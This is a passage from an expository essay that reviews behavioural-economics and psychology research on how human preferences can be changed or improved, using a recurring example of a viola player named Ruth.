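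In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) first showed 110 people, mostly undergraduates, six rules for choosing between gambles, using pictures in which coloured circles stood for the gambles. One rule was that someone who chooses A over B and B over C should choose A over C. For each rule, participants could either have the rule determine their choice or choose for themselves. About 85% used the rule, but only about 10% used reversed versions, such as one that would select C over A in the same case.

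The students then made 33 choices designed to lead them to break the rules. Those who had endorsed a rule broke it about as often as those who hadn't. Finally, they saw each conflict between a rule they had endorsed and their choices, and could change either or neither. They changed their choices in 47% of the 468 conflicts, dropped the rule in 13% and left the conflict unresolved in 37%. Nielsen and Rehbeck interpret the changed choices as mistakes by the students' own standards.

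These results seem to support Savage, but they differ greatly between rules. The rule closest to his is independence, which holds that mixing the same third gamble into two others shouldn't reverse your preference between them. Nielsen and Rehbeck also tested independence online with 500 people.

| Rule people had endorsed and then broken | Changed the choice | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
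|---|---|---|---|
| If A beats B and B beats C, A beats C | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| If A is best of A, B and C, it beats B alone | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Independence | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Independence, online | 31% | 24% | 40% |
| Reversed independence, online | 31% | 22% | 41% |

The last two rows give the most reason to doubt that reflection favours good rules. The online participants changed their choices to fit a rule designed to be unattractive as readily as they did to fit the real one. Some of them may have deferred to whatever rule was on the screen. Participants who did worse on a test of resisting quick, wrong answers changed their choices to fit independence about twice as often as they dropped the rule, while those who did better were about equally likely to do either. This is only a correlation, but it doesn't suggest that careful thinkers come to accept independence.

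Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the laboratory data so that a person who broke a rule many times didn't count many times over. People were clearly more willing to change their choices to fit the real rule than to fit its reverse for only two of the six rules, those in the first two rows of the table. Bayle and colleagues then tested the second of these online with 451 people. Participants who had endorsed the rule and broken it corrected 21% of their violations by changing their choices, compared with 7% for the reversed rule. So the rule had some appeal, but most of the conflicts remained. Bayle and colleagues suspect that people may not understand what the more complicated rules require, even after an explanation. A person who leaves a conflict unresolved may therefore have rejected the rule, misunderstood it or got tired.

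The method may also affect the results. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) contrasts asking people to endorse a rule in the abstract with confronting them with choices that break it. A rule can sound compelling until people see what they would have to give up to follow it, so those who endorse it first may feel bound to a principle they would otherwise have rejected.

Ruth's circular preferences among her friend, videos and rehearsal break one of the two rules that people do seem to want to follow, so she would probably like to repair the circle once she noticed it. Nielsen and Rehbeck counted how often people made their choices consistent, but did not test whether they would have done it the same way on another day. Depending on how Ruth repaired the circle, she could join the orchestra or stay on the sofa.

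### Practice in the market

Practice might make preferences more consistent where argument doesn't. In *Constructing Stable Preferences*, Hoeffler and Ariely (1999) describe a middle position between the views that people bring ready-made preferences to every choice and that they make them up on the spot. They report that most researchers believe consumers construct preferences when something is new to them. If so, preferences should become steadier with experience.

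In a study published in 2003, John List gave 148 people at a sports-card show in Florida one of two souvenirs at random, either a ticket stub from a famous baseball game or a certificate marking a pitcher's 300th win. He then offered to swap it for the other. About half of them should have accepted, since about half would have received the souvenir they liked less. Of the 74 dealers, 45% swapped, but only 23% of the 74 ordinary visitors did, as though holding a souvenir had made them prefer it. Economists call this the endowment effect. It was almost absent among the 30 visitors who traded cards most often, 14 of whom swapped, compared with only 3 of the other 44.

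Frequent traders might never have been reluctant to trade. List later encouraged a random selection of collectors to trade more, and their reluctance fell. Dirk Engelmann and Guillaume Hollard reported a similar laboratory result in 2010. They made some participants trade in practice rounds, and these participants then swapped freely. This suggests that people had been wary of trading rather than fond of what they held. If so, practice removed something that had kept them from acting on their preferences between the goods, more than it improved those preferences.

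Experience of markets may also increase the endowment effect. In 2014 Coren Apicella and colleagues reported an experiment with 91 Hadza, hunter-gatherers in Tanzania. Those in remote camps swapped about half the time, as people with no endowment effect would. Those living nearer to markets and tourists swapped only about a quarter of the time. The Hadza weren't assigned to their camps at random, so something else may explain the difference, but the results make it hard to maintain that people start out with the endowment effect and lose it through experience of markets.

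Being exploited can teach consistency too. In a 2003 study by Todd Cherry, Thomas Crocker and Jason Shogren, traders took advantage of students who chose one gamble but priced another higher, and these reversals became rarer. The students mainly lowered their prices for the long shots and kept their choices the same. But trading in a market didn't remove the influence of arbitrary starting points on the bidders who listened to noises for money. The two findings are compatible because students can notice losing money when their prices contradict their choices, but they have no such loss to notice when their prices are consistent, even if those prices began with a random number.

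### Liking what one has chosen

People can also come to prefer something because they chose it. In 1956 the psychologist Jack Brehm asked 225 women to rate household goods such as toasters, let each choose one of two as a gift, and had them rate everything again. They rated the goods they had chosen higher than before and the ones they had rejected lower. Hundreds of psychologists used this design over the next half-century, and most concluded that choosing changes what people like.

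Keith Chen and Jane Risen showed in 2010 that the ratings could move apart even if nobody's liking changed. Suppose a woman's real liking for a toaster is 6 and for a radio is 4, but each rating she gives is equally likely to be a point too high or too low. She first rates both at 5. Offered one of them, she takes the toaster because she likes it more. When she rates them again, her new ratings will average 6 and 4. The gap grows from 0 to an average of 2, although she liked the toaster more all along and the first ratings just missed the difference that her choice revealed.

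To check this, Chen and Risen had some people rate everything twice before choosing. The gap in ratings between the items they later chose and the ones they later rejected still grew from the first rating to the second. The choice can't have caused this, since it hadn't happened yet.

Later experiments have avoided this problem. In 2010, Tali Sharot and colleagues asked people to choose between holiday destinations whose names had supposedly flashed up too fast to read. No names had appeared, so the choices couldn't reflect what people already liked. Participants still gave higher ratings afterwards to the destinations they believed they had chosen. A 2021 review by Hadas Enisman and colleagues combined 43 studies that avoided Chen and Risen's objection, with 2,191 participants. On average, choosing moved the ratings of chosen and rejected options apart by about 0.4 of a standard deviation,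 so the effect seems real but modest.

According to Kanwal and Tran, choices change preferences most often when people's initial preferences are weak or uncertain. These are also the cases where people most need to reflect. Ruth might waver between going to rehearsal and seeing her friend, then choose rehearsal because it is raining and the hall is nearer. If she then finds that she prefers rehearsals, her preference has become more definite, and she might feel that she had discovered what she wanted all along. But if it had been dry, she could have seen her friend instead and come to feel the same way about that.

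### Agreeing about the question

Discussion can make a group's preferences more consistent even if each member's preferences were already consistent. Suppose three members of Ruth's orchestra are deciding whether to give two, four or eight concerts a year. The first prefers two, then four, then eight. The second prefers four, then eight, then two. The third prefers eight, but thinks that if the orchestra won't give eight it should give as few as possible, so she ranks two next and four last. Each member's ranking is consistent, but a majority prefers two to four, four to eight, and eight to two, so the group's preferences are circular.

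Now suppose that after talking it over, the third player decides that the question is how busy the orchestra should be. She still wants eight concerts, but she now prefers four to two, so four beats both alternatives. All three players have the same first choices as before, and have agreed only on what the question is.

Political scientists call such rankings single-peaked. The options lie along a line, each person has a favourite point on it, and she likes options less the further they are from that point. In 2013, Christian List, Robert Luskin, James Fishkin and Iain McLean asked whether discussion brings the rankings of real groups closer to this pattern. (Christian List is a philosopher, not the economist who went to the card show.) They used deliberative polls, in which a random sample of the public answers a questionnaire, then spends a day or more reading balanced briefings, talking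 in small groups and questioning experts. Participants then answer the questionnaire again. The topics included electricity supply in Texas and whether Australia should become a republic.

List and his co-authors measured the largest share of participants whose rankings fitted a single arrangement of the options along a line. With three options, a ranking fits as long as it doesn't put the middle option last. At least one option is ranked last by no more than a third of people, and putting that option in the middle makes at least two thirds of the rankings fit. Improvements therefore have to be judged against a minimum of two thirds, not zero. The share generally rose after discussion. It rose more on issues that people had thought little about, and among participants who seemed to have deliberated more effectively. Agreement about which option was best did not generally increase.

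An experiment in and around New Haven, Connecticut, published by Cynthia Farrar and colleagues in 2010, gives a better idea of what caused such changes. Half the participants discussed an airport expansion first, and the other half started with the sharing of tax revenue between towns. The researchers surveyed everyone between the two discussions. Discussion had only a slight effect on views about the airport, which people had been arguing about for years, but a much larger effect on views about tax sharing, which hardly anyone had considered.

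This could mean that people were working out what they thought, but they could also have picked up a way of framing the issue from whoever wrote the briefings and listed the options. A group's rankings could be orderly along a line someone else had chosen, much as the students' prices were orderly around a number someone had suggested. If the orchestra's committee asks only how many concerts to give, the players may never consider whether to play in hospitals. Ranking the options along that line would help them reach a decision, but it wouldn't show that the committee had asked the right question.

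In some newer polls, people moved closer together on what to do. In 2019 Fishkin and others brought together more than 500 registered American voters to discuss five issues, including immigration and health care, over a long weekend, and gave the same questionnaires to a control group that stayed at home. Republicans and Democrats moved towards each other on many of the proposals that had divided them most, and came to dislike each other less. This result differs from that of the 2013 study. Two parties can move closer together while their members' rankings remain disordered, and a group can agree on how to arrange the options along a line while its members still prefer opposite ends.

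When the organisers questioned the voters again about a year later, those who had attended still voted differently from the control group. By contrast, most participants in the other experiments spent about an hour choosing between small gambles, souvenirs or unpleasant noises, and none of them had to live with a new set of wants. People may think harder when more is at stake, so these experiments could underestimate what reflection can do. They could also overestimate the value of practice, because people get practice with small, frequent choices but not with large ones. Ruth can spend some Tuesdays at rehearsal and others with her friend and compare them, but she can't try giving up her job for the viola several times to see whether her answer settles.

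## Trials of tools and surroundings that change what people want

Besides thinking about their wants, people can try to change them by rearranging their surroundings or altering themselves directly. In *Ecological Engineering* (2012), the philosopher Neil Levy argued that rearranging the surroundings is likely to work better than drugs or genetic changes. He wrote that many human limitations come from dispositions that are also useful, and that the available enhancements seem to have significant drawbacks. For example, Ruth is easily distracted, so she practises the viola badly with her phone in the room, but she would also look up quickly if she smelled smoke. A pill that fixed her attention on the viola might stop her noticing either the phone or the smoke. Putting the phone in a drawer would remove that distraction without changing her attention.

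The argument is weaker when a disposition is no longer useful, such as a large appetite in most people who take semaglutide to lose weight. Many of them say they think about food much less while taking the drug. But they tend to regain weight when they stop, so even here the change depends on continued treatment.

### Will-power outside the head

Levy's proposal fits the view that part of willpower lies outside the person. Most people can't multiply 43 by 87 in their heads, but they can with a pencil, because they can write down the intermediate results. In *Procrastination and the Extended Will*, Heath and Anderson (2009) argue that self-control works in much the same way. People who seem strong-willed have often arranged their lives so that they rarely need willpower.

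Running shoes placed in front of the coffee maker remind their owner to run before she opens the newspaper. A house Gerrit Rietveld designed in 1924 had a fold-down desk by the front door, stocked with paper and stamps, so the owner could answer a letter as soon as she opened it. Other arrangements, such as software that blocks the internet for part of the day, make the wrong thing harder to do. People also rely on each other for self-control. They accept deadlines, join teams they don't want to let down, and leave the shopping to whichever partner is less likely to buy junk food.

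Heath and Anderson also cite experiments in which resisting one temptation left people less able to resist the next. But when 23 laboratories repeated an experiment of this kind in 2016 with more than 2,000 people, they found almost no effect. The rest of the argument requires only that people manage better with help from their surroundings than without it, whether or not resisting temptation uses up will-power.

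Hyperbolic discounting, which Heath and Anderson use to model procrastination, can explain how such help works. In this model, a reward loses value steeply at first as the delay grows, then more gently. Suppose Ruth divides the value of any reward by the hours she must wait for it, plus one. Videos are worth 4 to her and start at eight, while the satisfaction of having rehearsed is worth 10 and arrives at eleven. A day ahead, the videos are worth 4/25 = 0.16 and rehearsal 10/28 = 0.36, so she plans to rehearse. At eight o'clock the videos are worth 4 and rehearsal 10/4 = 2.5, so she stays in. If a time lock held the videos back for 40 minutes, they would be worth only 2.4 at eight, and she would go.

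With the lock, Ruth doesn't need to fight her preference at eight o'clock, because she now prefers to leave the house. But the 4 and the 10 haven't changed, so without the lock she will be back on the sofa next Tuesday.

### Changing the behaviour and leaving the want

A serious objection to improving preferences through surroundings is that removing a temptation may change what people do without changing what they want. Heath and Anderson distinguish a man who persuades himself that washing up is fun, and so loses the inclination to put it off, from one who still has that inclination but uses a trick to get the washing up done.

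It is also not obvious that the earlier, calmer preference should take priority. Heath and Anderson mention a study of women who had decided before labour to do without pain relief. Most changed their minds once the pain was strong, and almost all of those returned to their original view within three months. A device that held them to their first decision would have protected a stable preference, but they arguably knew more about what they were choosing once they were in labour.

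Researchers can look for a change in what people want by taking the tool away and watching what happens. If the old behaviour returns immediately, the new behaviour probably depended entirely on the tool. If the new behaviour lasts, the want may have changed, although habit, skill or a loss of physical dependence could also explain it. Researchers can't do this if they stop the trial when the treatment ends.

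### Money at stake and limits on a phone

*Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is* (Giné, Karlan and Zinman, 2010) reports a trial of a contract to stop smoking. In 2006 and 2007, staff of a bank on the Philippine island of Mindanao approached 2,000 smokers and offered the contract to 781 of them, chosen at random. Smokers who signed opened an account with at least 50 pesos, about a dollar, and in most cases a collector visited each week for further deposits. After six months they took a urine test. The bank returned the money to those who passed and gave everyone else's to charity.

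Only 83 people, or 11%, signed. They deposited about 550 pesos on average, roughly what they would have spent on cigarettes in six months, and 54 of them lost their deposits.

The bank returned at twelve months to test people with a day or two's notice, when they no longer had money at stake. Smokers who had received the offer, including the large majority who turned it down, were 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points more likely to pass than the control group. Between 9% and 15% of the control group passed, so the offer raised quitting by more than a third. The estimates vary because more than 800 smokers took no test, and Giné and colleagues tried several assumptions about them.

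Some effect of the contracts lasted after they ended, but a urine test can't show that it was a change in what people wanted. Of the 29 signers who passed at six months, 14 passed again at twelve. Interviewers spoke to three signers in 2009, and one of them had relapsed soon after the year was up. She worked in a go-go bar where customers kept offering her cigarettes. During the contract, she had refused them for fear of losing her savings. She still craved cigarettes and still had a tentative plan to quit, and the only difference was that she no longer had a contract. The other two still didn't smoke, and both thought they would have given up eventually anyway.

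These results give Levy some support, since the effect on those who signed was larger than the effects usually found in trials of nicotine patches and gum. Those trials took place elsewhere, with different smokers, so the comparison is loose. Karlan was also president of a company that offered commitment contracts online, as the article disclosed. The bank offered another 603 smokers a card with a picture such as a blackened lung. Nearly all of them accepted it, but the cards had no clear effect on quitting, and a year later only about one in twenty still used them.

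In *Digital Addiction* (2021), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song studied a problem closer to Ruth's among 1,933 American adults in 2020. An app recorded the time participants spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers on their phones. The average was 153 minutes a day at the start. Some participants, chosen at random, could set daily limits for each app that took effect the next day, but nobody paid them to do so. Their use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over twelve weeks, and 78% still had limits strict enough to matter at the end.

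They would also have given up $4.20 on average to keep the limits for three more weeks. That amount measures a second-order preference, because they would be paying to restrict their own future choices. But about half of the time they saved went to other apps on the same phone, where they had been less likely to set limits. Their desire for distraction seems to have shifted to those apps rather than faded.

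Allcott and colleagues also paid a random group $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use of the apps over three weeks. The group's use fell by 56 minutes a day. In the three weeks after the payments stopped, the group still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the control group, and in the three weeks after that, 12 minutes less. The researchers interpret this as habit formation, meaning that using something less now reduces the demand for it later.

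The payments seem to have weakened the pull of the apps, but not for long. The effect shrank by about a third from one three-week period to the next. If it kept shrinking at that rate, as the study's model implies, it would fall to about five minutes after another six weeks. Three weeks of payment apparently isn't enough to change a years-old habit much. The limits had a steadier effect, presumably because people still had them.

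Participants also said how much they would ideally have changed their phone use. At the start, 42% were content with it and nearly everyone else wanted less. The payments narrowed the average gap between ideal and actual use by about 9 percentage points, and the limits narrowed it by about 5. Most trials give weaker evidence that participants endorse the change. Recorded use fell so much that participants had probably come closer to what they already wanted, though the gap could also have narrowed because their ideals moved.

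A later brief on the same trial, *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), lists reasons for caution. The participants were volunteers, and the trial took place in a pandemic year, before short videos had spread across the platforms. The surveys also guided participants through setting their limits. Phones now commonly offer similar tools, but few people use them.

### Training the want itself

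Other trials have tried to change people so that they don't need a lock or contract. In a study published in 2021, Mirjam Stieger and her co-authors tested a coaching app with 1,523 adults. Participants chose a personality trait to change, and many wanted to be more conscientious, more outgoing or less prone to worry. The app then coached them for three months with exercises, reminders and a chatbot.

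People who wanted more of a trait reported moving towards their goal by about half a standard deviation, and those who wanted less of one reported moving slightly further. Friends, relatives and partners also reported increases of about a third of a standard deviation, but they didn't reliably notice the decreases. The changes were still there three months after the coaching ended.

Traits overlap with preferences, because someone who becomes more outgoing usually comes to want more company. The participants chose the direction of change themselves, so the change followed a second-order preference, and it lasted after they stopped using the app. The evidence is less objective than a urine test, though, because someone who has worked for three months at being tidier has good reason to describe herself as tidier. Friends may see new behaviour without knowing whether it still takes effort. The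 control group waited only one month before getting the app, so the randomized comparison covers only the first month of coaching.

Children don't usually choose which traits their teachers try to develop in them. Sule Alan and Seda Ertac tested a randomly assigned course in patience in Istanbul primary schools and reported the results in 2018. The children's own teachers taught them to imagine their future selves. In one story, a girl saving for a bicycle travels forward in time and sees what will happen if she saves her money and if she spends it.

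Children who took the course were more willing to wait for a larger number of real gifts instead of taking fewer right away. The difference was still there almost three years later, and the results were similar in a second group of schools. The children were also less likely to get a low grade for behaviour.

Three years is long enough to rule out a passing wish to please the teacher. But the course could have worked in at least two ways. The children may have come to care more about the future, or they may have cared all along and learned to picture it. If they learned to picture it, their preference improved in the way that full-information theories recommend, because they could now imagine the outcomes they were choosing between. Their choices between gifts don't show which of these happened, or whether the children were glad to have become more patient.

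In a trial with about 700 families in Cologne and Bonn, Fabian Kosse and his co-authors randomly chose a little over 200 children from poorer homes to receive a mentor for a year. The mentors were volunteers, mostly students, who spent an afternoon a week with a child cooking, playing or going on outings, without teaching a course in kindness. The researchers combined how much the children shared in games, how far they trusted others and how helpful their mothers said they were in daily life into one measure.

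In results published in 2020, the mentored children scored higher than the control group, and they still did two years after the programme ended. The increase was large enough to close much of the gap between children from poorer and richer homes. The mentors seem to have made up for attention that some of the children weren't getting at home.

Of these trials, this one comes closest to what Ruth hopes the orchestra will do for her, because the change in the children lasted after they stopped meeting their mentors. Mothers knew which children had mentors, which could have biased their answers, but it couldn't have affected what the children gave away in the games. Generosity also benefits other people, so we can welcome the result without deciding whether it was better for the child. The participants in both trials were children, so it would be rash to expect as much change from a year of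 Tuesdays with the orchestra at Ruth's age.

### A platform that people would rather nobody used

The problem isn't always what each person wants. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) report experiments, with real money at stake, on American college students who used TikTok and Instagram. They first asked how much a student would need to be paid to leave a platform for four weeks while everyone else stayed. They then asked what it would be worth to the student if the others at the university left too.

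In the 2023 working paper, the average student wanted $59 to quit TikTok while others stayed, but would have paid $28 to have everyone quit, including herself. For Instagram, the figures were $47 and $10. Large shares of each platform's active users would have preferred that it not exist.

For example, suppose Ruth has nine friends who all use the same app. Using it is worth 1 to her whatever they do. Not using it is worth 4 if none of them use it, because they meet in person instead, and 1 less for each friend who still uses it and makes plans without her.

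| | All nine friends use it | No friend uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth uses it | 1 | 1 |
| Ruth doesn't use it | −5 | 4 |

If everyone else uses the app, Ruth loses 6 by leaving, so she stays. The others reason the same way, and all ten end up with 1 each when they could have had 4. If an economist asked how much she would have to be paid to leave on her own, she would say 6. Most of that 6 is the harm the app does to people who don't use it, but the economist might wrongly conclude that the app does her a lot of good.

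Ruth needs others to leave the app with her. Resolve won't help her here, and neither will better preferences, since she already prefers the world without the app. If eight of the ten agree to leave together, each of them has two friends still on the app and gets 4 − 2 = 2, which is better than going back. The last two will then want to leave as well. If only six leave, each gets 4 − 4 = 0 and is tempted to return. So the agreement should bind people only once enough of them have signed.

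In a pledge called Wait Until 8th, American parents promise not to give a child a smartphone before the end of eighth grade, when most children are about 14. The promise takes effect only once ten families in the same year at the same school have signed. A 2026 brief by Allcott and colleagues reports that more than 145,000 families have joined since 2017. This shows that many parents want to avoid giving their children smartphones early, but it doesn't show how waiting affects the children.

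Quitting together is often harder than it looks in the table. If the app were worth 5 to the only person still using it, each person would be tempted to return once the others had left, so the group would need a penalty for returning as well as a promise to leave. The group also has to include people Ruth knows, since she gains nothing when strangers log off. Some students wanted the platforms to exist, so a ban would give the majority what it wants at the expense of those students.

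The trap also affects how we should read the phone trial, whose participants cut their use while their friends carried on as before. If one person's use draws in others, friends who cut down together might find it easier and keep it up for longer. The trial couldn't test that because it recruited people one at a time.

### Changing what the feed shows

People who can't leave a platform could instead change what it shows them. Platforms mostly rank posts by what holds users' attention. *It's Time to Rethink the Assumptions* (Sgarro and Ramachandran, 2025) argues that this ranking builds the theory of revealed preference into the software.

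In a 2025 study, Smitha Milli and her co-authors compared this kind of ranking with what people said they wanted. They showed about 800 Twitter users posts picked by the platform's algorithm, along with the latest posts from accounts they followed. The algorithm's picks contained more anger and more hostility to political opponents, and users did not prefer its political posts to the others. When the researchers reordered the posts by users' own ratings, the hostile ones became rarer, but users may also have seen more posts they already agreed with. The researchers measured whether users endorsed individual posts but didn't follow people using the new ranking over time, so the study couldn't show whether their tastes would change.

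Another 2025 project, led by Farnaz Jahanbakhsh, let users set weights for broad values such as tradition, achievement and care for others, and ranked their feeds to match. In experiments with 141 and 250 people, users built feeds that reflected their chosen values and differed a good deal from their usual ones. This also measures endorsement, in that it tests whether a feed matches a stated ideal. But a person may admire a feed full of benevolence and wisdom and still stop opening it after a week. Anyone who hopes to improve preferences would want to know whether she came to enjoy it.

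Tiziano Piccardi and his co-authors ran a trial on X, formerly Twitter, before the 2024 American election and published it in *Science* in 2025. For ten days, a browser extension reordered the feeds of 1,256 volunteers. It used a language model to find posts that expressed contempt for the other party or for democratic norms, then showed some people fewer of them and others more. Seeing fewer made people feel about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and seeing more made them feel about two points colder. The researchers compared this to the change across the whole country over roughly three years.

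The trial measured attitudes, emotions and use. A volunteer who felt warmer would have the same score whether she was grateful for the change or resented having her indignation managed. The volunteers hadn't chosen the new order, so no second-order preference guided the change in their feelings. Ten days is also too short to tell whether the warmth would have lasted after they stopped using the extension.

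A trial that Germain Gauthier and his co-authors published in *Nature* in 2026 suggests that the effects of a social media feed can persist after people stop using it. In 2023, they assigned nearly 5,000 American users of X to either its algorithmic feed or a chronological one for seven weeks. People who switched to the algorithmic feed used X more, and some of their political opinions became more conservative. Switching the algorithm off did not have the opposite effect, probably because it had led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following.

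That trial also measured attitudes and use, so it doesn't show whether people approved of its effects on them. But it complicates the advice to try something for a while and go back if you don't like it. If Ruth tried a new feed for seven weeks and then restored her old settings, she would still be following the accounts it had led her to, and she would be judging the experiment partly by their views.

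## What institutions, media and communities have done to preferences

The trials of feeds lasted weeks, and even the mentoring trial gave children mentors for only a year. People spend decades under the same economic system and among the same neighbours, which could change their wants far more. But researchers can't randomly assign people to a country or a religion, so they need other ways to separate an institution's effects from the other differences between people who live under it and people who don't.

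### How institutions form preferences

Economists call a preference endogenous if it is partly a product of the institutions and circumstances a person lives in. In *Endogenous Preferences*, Bowles (1998) argued that most preferences are endogenous and that people usually acquire them unintentionally, as they acquire an accent. He described five ways markets and other economic institutions can shape preferences.

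Markets can change how people see a choice. Elizabeth Hoffman and her co-authors asked people to share $10 with a stranger. Those who had earned the right to divide the money by winning a quiz, and who heard the task described as an exchange, offered significantly less than those who were chosen at random and simply told to divide it.

Rewards can weaken other motives. In a 1974 study, William Upton offered money to some of 1,261 prospective blood donors in Kansas City and Denver. People who had often given blood before were substantially less likely to give if he offered them money. The less committed seemed slightly more likely to give if offered money, though that could have been chance.

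Markets also affect which reputations are worth having. A reputation for generosity is worth a lot to someone who deals with the same few neighbours all her life, but little to someone who trades once with a stranger. Work also influences preferences, because people apply what succeeds there to the rest of their lives. Paul Breer and Edwin Locke reported in 1965 that in under four hours they had changed people's attitudes to matters as remote as family life, just by giving them different sets of tasks.

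Institutions affect whom children learn from. Erich Fromm and Michael Maccoby studied a Mexican village where the economy was changing. Some people who had been misfits under the old conditions did well under the new ones, became leaders, and could then influence how the next generation grew up.

Bowles also gives a model of how habits spread, which shows that a preference can be common without being good for the people who have it. Suppose everyone in a village either lends out tools for nothing or rents them out, and the proportion who lend is *p*. Renting pays better when there are plenty of lenders to borrow from, so say it pays 2*p* − 1.2 more than lending. If children copied whoever did better, the village would settle at *p* = 0.6, where both habits pay the same. Now suppose children also copy whatever most people do, which pulls them towards lending with a strength of *p* − 0.5. If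 both influences have equal weight, the village settles where they cancel out:

*p* − 0.5 = 2*p* − 1.2, so *p* = 0.7.

Lenders are now 0.2 worse off than renters, but lending survives because most people do it. A visitor who saw that 70% of villagers lend their tools might wrongly conclude that lending is the better way to live.

As with time locks and smoking contracts, all this evidence could reflect changes in what people do without changes in what they want. Bowles counts something as a preference only if it also explains what people do outside the institution that produced it. The people in Hoffman's experiment may have been as generous as ever but thought that an exchange called for less generosity. Carpenter (2005), in *Endogenous Social Preferences*, reported a stronger effect, in which taking part in an experimental market made people care less about each other. But a laboratory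 effect may not last once people go home. Bowles conceded that little of the evidence for his five effects would convince a confirmed sceptic.

### A fine for late parents

*A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) reports a 1998 experiment at ten private day-care centres in Haifa. The centres closed at four in the afternoon, but parents often came late, and a teacher had to wait with the children. After counting late parents for four weeks, the researchers introduced a fine at six of the centres, chosen at random. Parents who were more than ten minutes late owed 10 shekels per child, a little under $3.

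The six centres with the fine each averaged 8 late pick-ups a week before it began, about 16 while it was in force, and about 19 in the four weeks after it ended. At the four centres without a fine, the average fell from 10 to about 8 over the whole period.

The researchers give two main explanations. Parents may have felt at first that they were imposing on a kind teacher, and once there was a fine, that they were buying a service they could use as often as they liked. They then went on treating it as a service after the fine was removed. Or they may have worried at first that the centre would do something drastic, such as excluding their child, if they were late too often. They may have taken the small fine to mean that nothing worse would happen, and still believed this after it was removed.

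On the first explanation, the parents lost a scruple, which is arguably a change in what they wanted. On the second, their wants stayed the same, but they had learned something about the manager. Gneezy and Rustichini say that their data can't rule out either explanation. So a change in behaviour that outlasts its cause may only reflect changed beliefs, though in the trials of tools it seemed a good sign that people's wants had changed.

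Fines don't always backfire. Late pick-ups fell by 40%, from about 159 a month to 96, after the French town of Asnières-sur-Seine began fining late parents at its 32 after-school centres in 2013 (Deschamps and Pénin, 2014, *La construction d'une sanction*). The town had consulted parents about the scheme and explained that it was introducing the fine because lateness caused trouble for the staff. The fine rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and the town could exclude a child as a last resort, so parents had no reason to think a few euros was the worst they faced. Deschamps and Pénin compared the same town in two successive years, so something else may have contributed to the fall, and they can't tell which feature of the scheme mattered most.

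Other researchers later described the Haifa situation in an online survey. Respondents said that a fine would make them late less often, and that they would go back to their old habits once it ended. People may not predict their own behaviour well, but the result is another reason not to generalise from six day-care centres. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes (2011), in *Economic incentives and social preferences*, reviewed 50 experimental studies and found that incentives could either displace people's moral motives or strengthen them.

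### Forty-five years on one side of a border

*Good Bye Lenin (or Not?)* (Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln, 2005) tested, after communism ended in East Germany, whether 45 years of living under it had changed what people wanted. The Allied armies had decided where the border between East and West ran, so people's views about the state presumably hadn't determined which side became communist.

Two economists found that East Germans surveyed in 1997 and 2002 were more likely than West Germans to want the state to provide for people who were old, ill or out of work. The difference remained after the economists allowed for economic incentives, such as poorer people's stake in redistribution. It was larger among older people, who had lived under communism for longer. East Germans' views were moving towards those of West Germans, and the economists estimated that the gap would take one to two generations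 to close.

East Germans still wanted more redistribution than West Germans 27 years after reunification, and convergence had slowed, according to Fuchs-Schündeln and Bondar's *Good Bye Lenin Revisited*. People born after reunification also seem to have taken on some of their parents' preferences, although they never lived under communism.

This is better evidence of a changed preference than the Haifa study, because the views lasted for decades under different institutions and were also held by people who had never lived under the old ones. It is less clear how communism produced these views. *The Effects of Communism on Popular Preferences*, a summary from NBER, the American economic research institute that published the first study, quotes two explanations suggested by the researchers. Schools may have taught people to favour the state, or people may have got used to a large public sector.

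The comparison also has a weakness, which the economists Sascha Becker, Lukas Mergele and Ludger Woessmann described in 2020. East and West differed before the war in ways that might affect political views, such as the share of people in working-class jobs. About a fifth of the East's population left for the West before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961, and those who left differed from those who stayed. If people who disliked state control were more likely to leave, the East would have ended up more favourable to it even if communism had changed nobody's mind.

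Even a perfect comparison couldn't show whether East or West Germans had the better preferences. Both had spent 45 years getting used to their own institutions, so western views weren't a neutral baseline for judging eastern ones.

### Soap operas and smaller families

A new television signal is easier to study than a new economic system because it reaches some places earlier than others. In a 2012 paper, Eliana La Ferrara, Alberto Chong and Suzanne Duryea studied the spread of Rede Globo, the network that dominated Brazilian soap operas. Brazilian women had about six children each in 1960 and fewer than three by 1991, but in 115 Globo soaps, 72% of the leading female characters under 50 had no children and another 21% had one.

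The researchers used census records to work out when women had given birth, and compared the same places before and after Globo arrived. Once women could receive the signal, their chance of giving birth in a given year fell by about half a percentage point, or 5% of the average. Women with about a year and a half more schooling had a similarly lower chance. Globo's effect was larger for poorer women.

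Births didn't fall in the year before Globo's signal arrived, or when a rival network arrived that mostly showed imported programmes. This suggests that Globo hadn't just expanded into places where families were about to shrink anyway. The rival network's lack of effect also makes it unlikely that births fell just because people were staying up to watch television instead of having sex. Parents were clearly paying attention to the soaps. In areas with Globo, about a third of the lists of the 20 most popular baby names included the name of a leading character from that year, compared with under a tenth elsewhere.

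The researchers followed births until 1991, while the broadcasts continued, so they couldn't test whether the effect would fade if the broadcasts stopped. A woman who decides at 40 not to have another child usually can't reverse that decision, so her family would stay smaller even if her wishes changed back.

Birth records can't show whether the soaps improved what women wanted, because they look the same whatever a woman's reason for having fewer children. Some women may have wanted fewer children all along and learned from television that a small family was respectable. They would have raised their hopes after seeing more options, which is the reverse of an adaptive preference. Others may have wanted whatever glamorous people had.

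### When a score replaces a value

Unlike soap operas, which show people a way to live, many institutions use published scores and rankings to tell people how well they are doing. In *Value Capture*, Nguyen (2024) describes a relative who went on holiday to Europe with two friends, hoping for museums, operas and long dinners. The friends wore step counters and wouldn't go to the opera because it involved too few steps. They also cancelled dinners when they hadn't reached the day's target.

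Value capture begins with a person whose values are rich, or who is still working out what they are. Suppose Ruth joins an orchestra to make music with other people, though she couldn't say exactly what she hopes to get from it. An institution then offers such a person a simple version of what they value, usually a number. Ruth's practice app counts the minutes she plays and the days in a row she has played. She starts to base her decisions on these numbers, skipping the pub after rehearsal to keep up her streak and playing scales because they are easier to fit in than duets.

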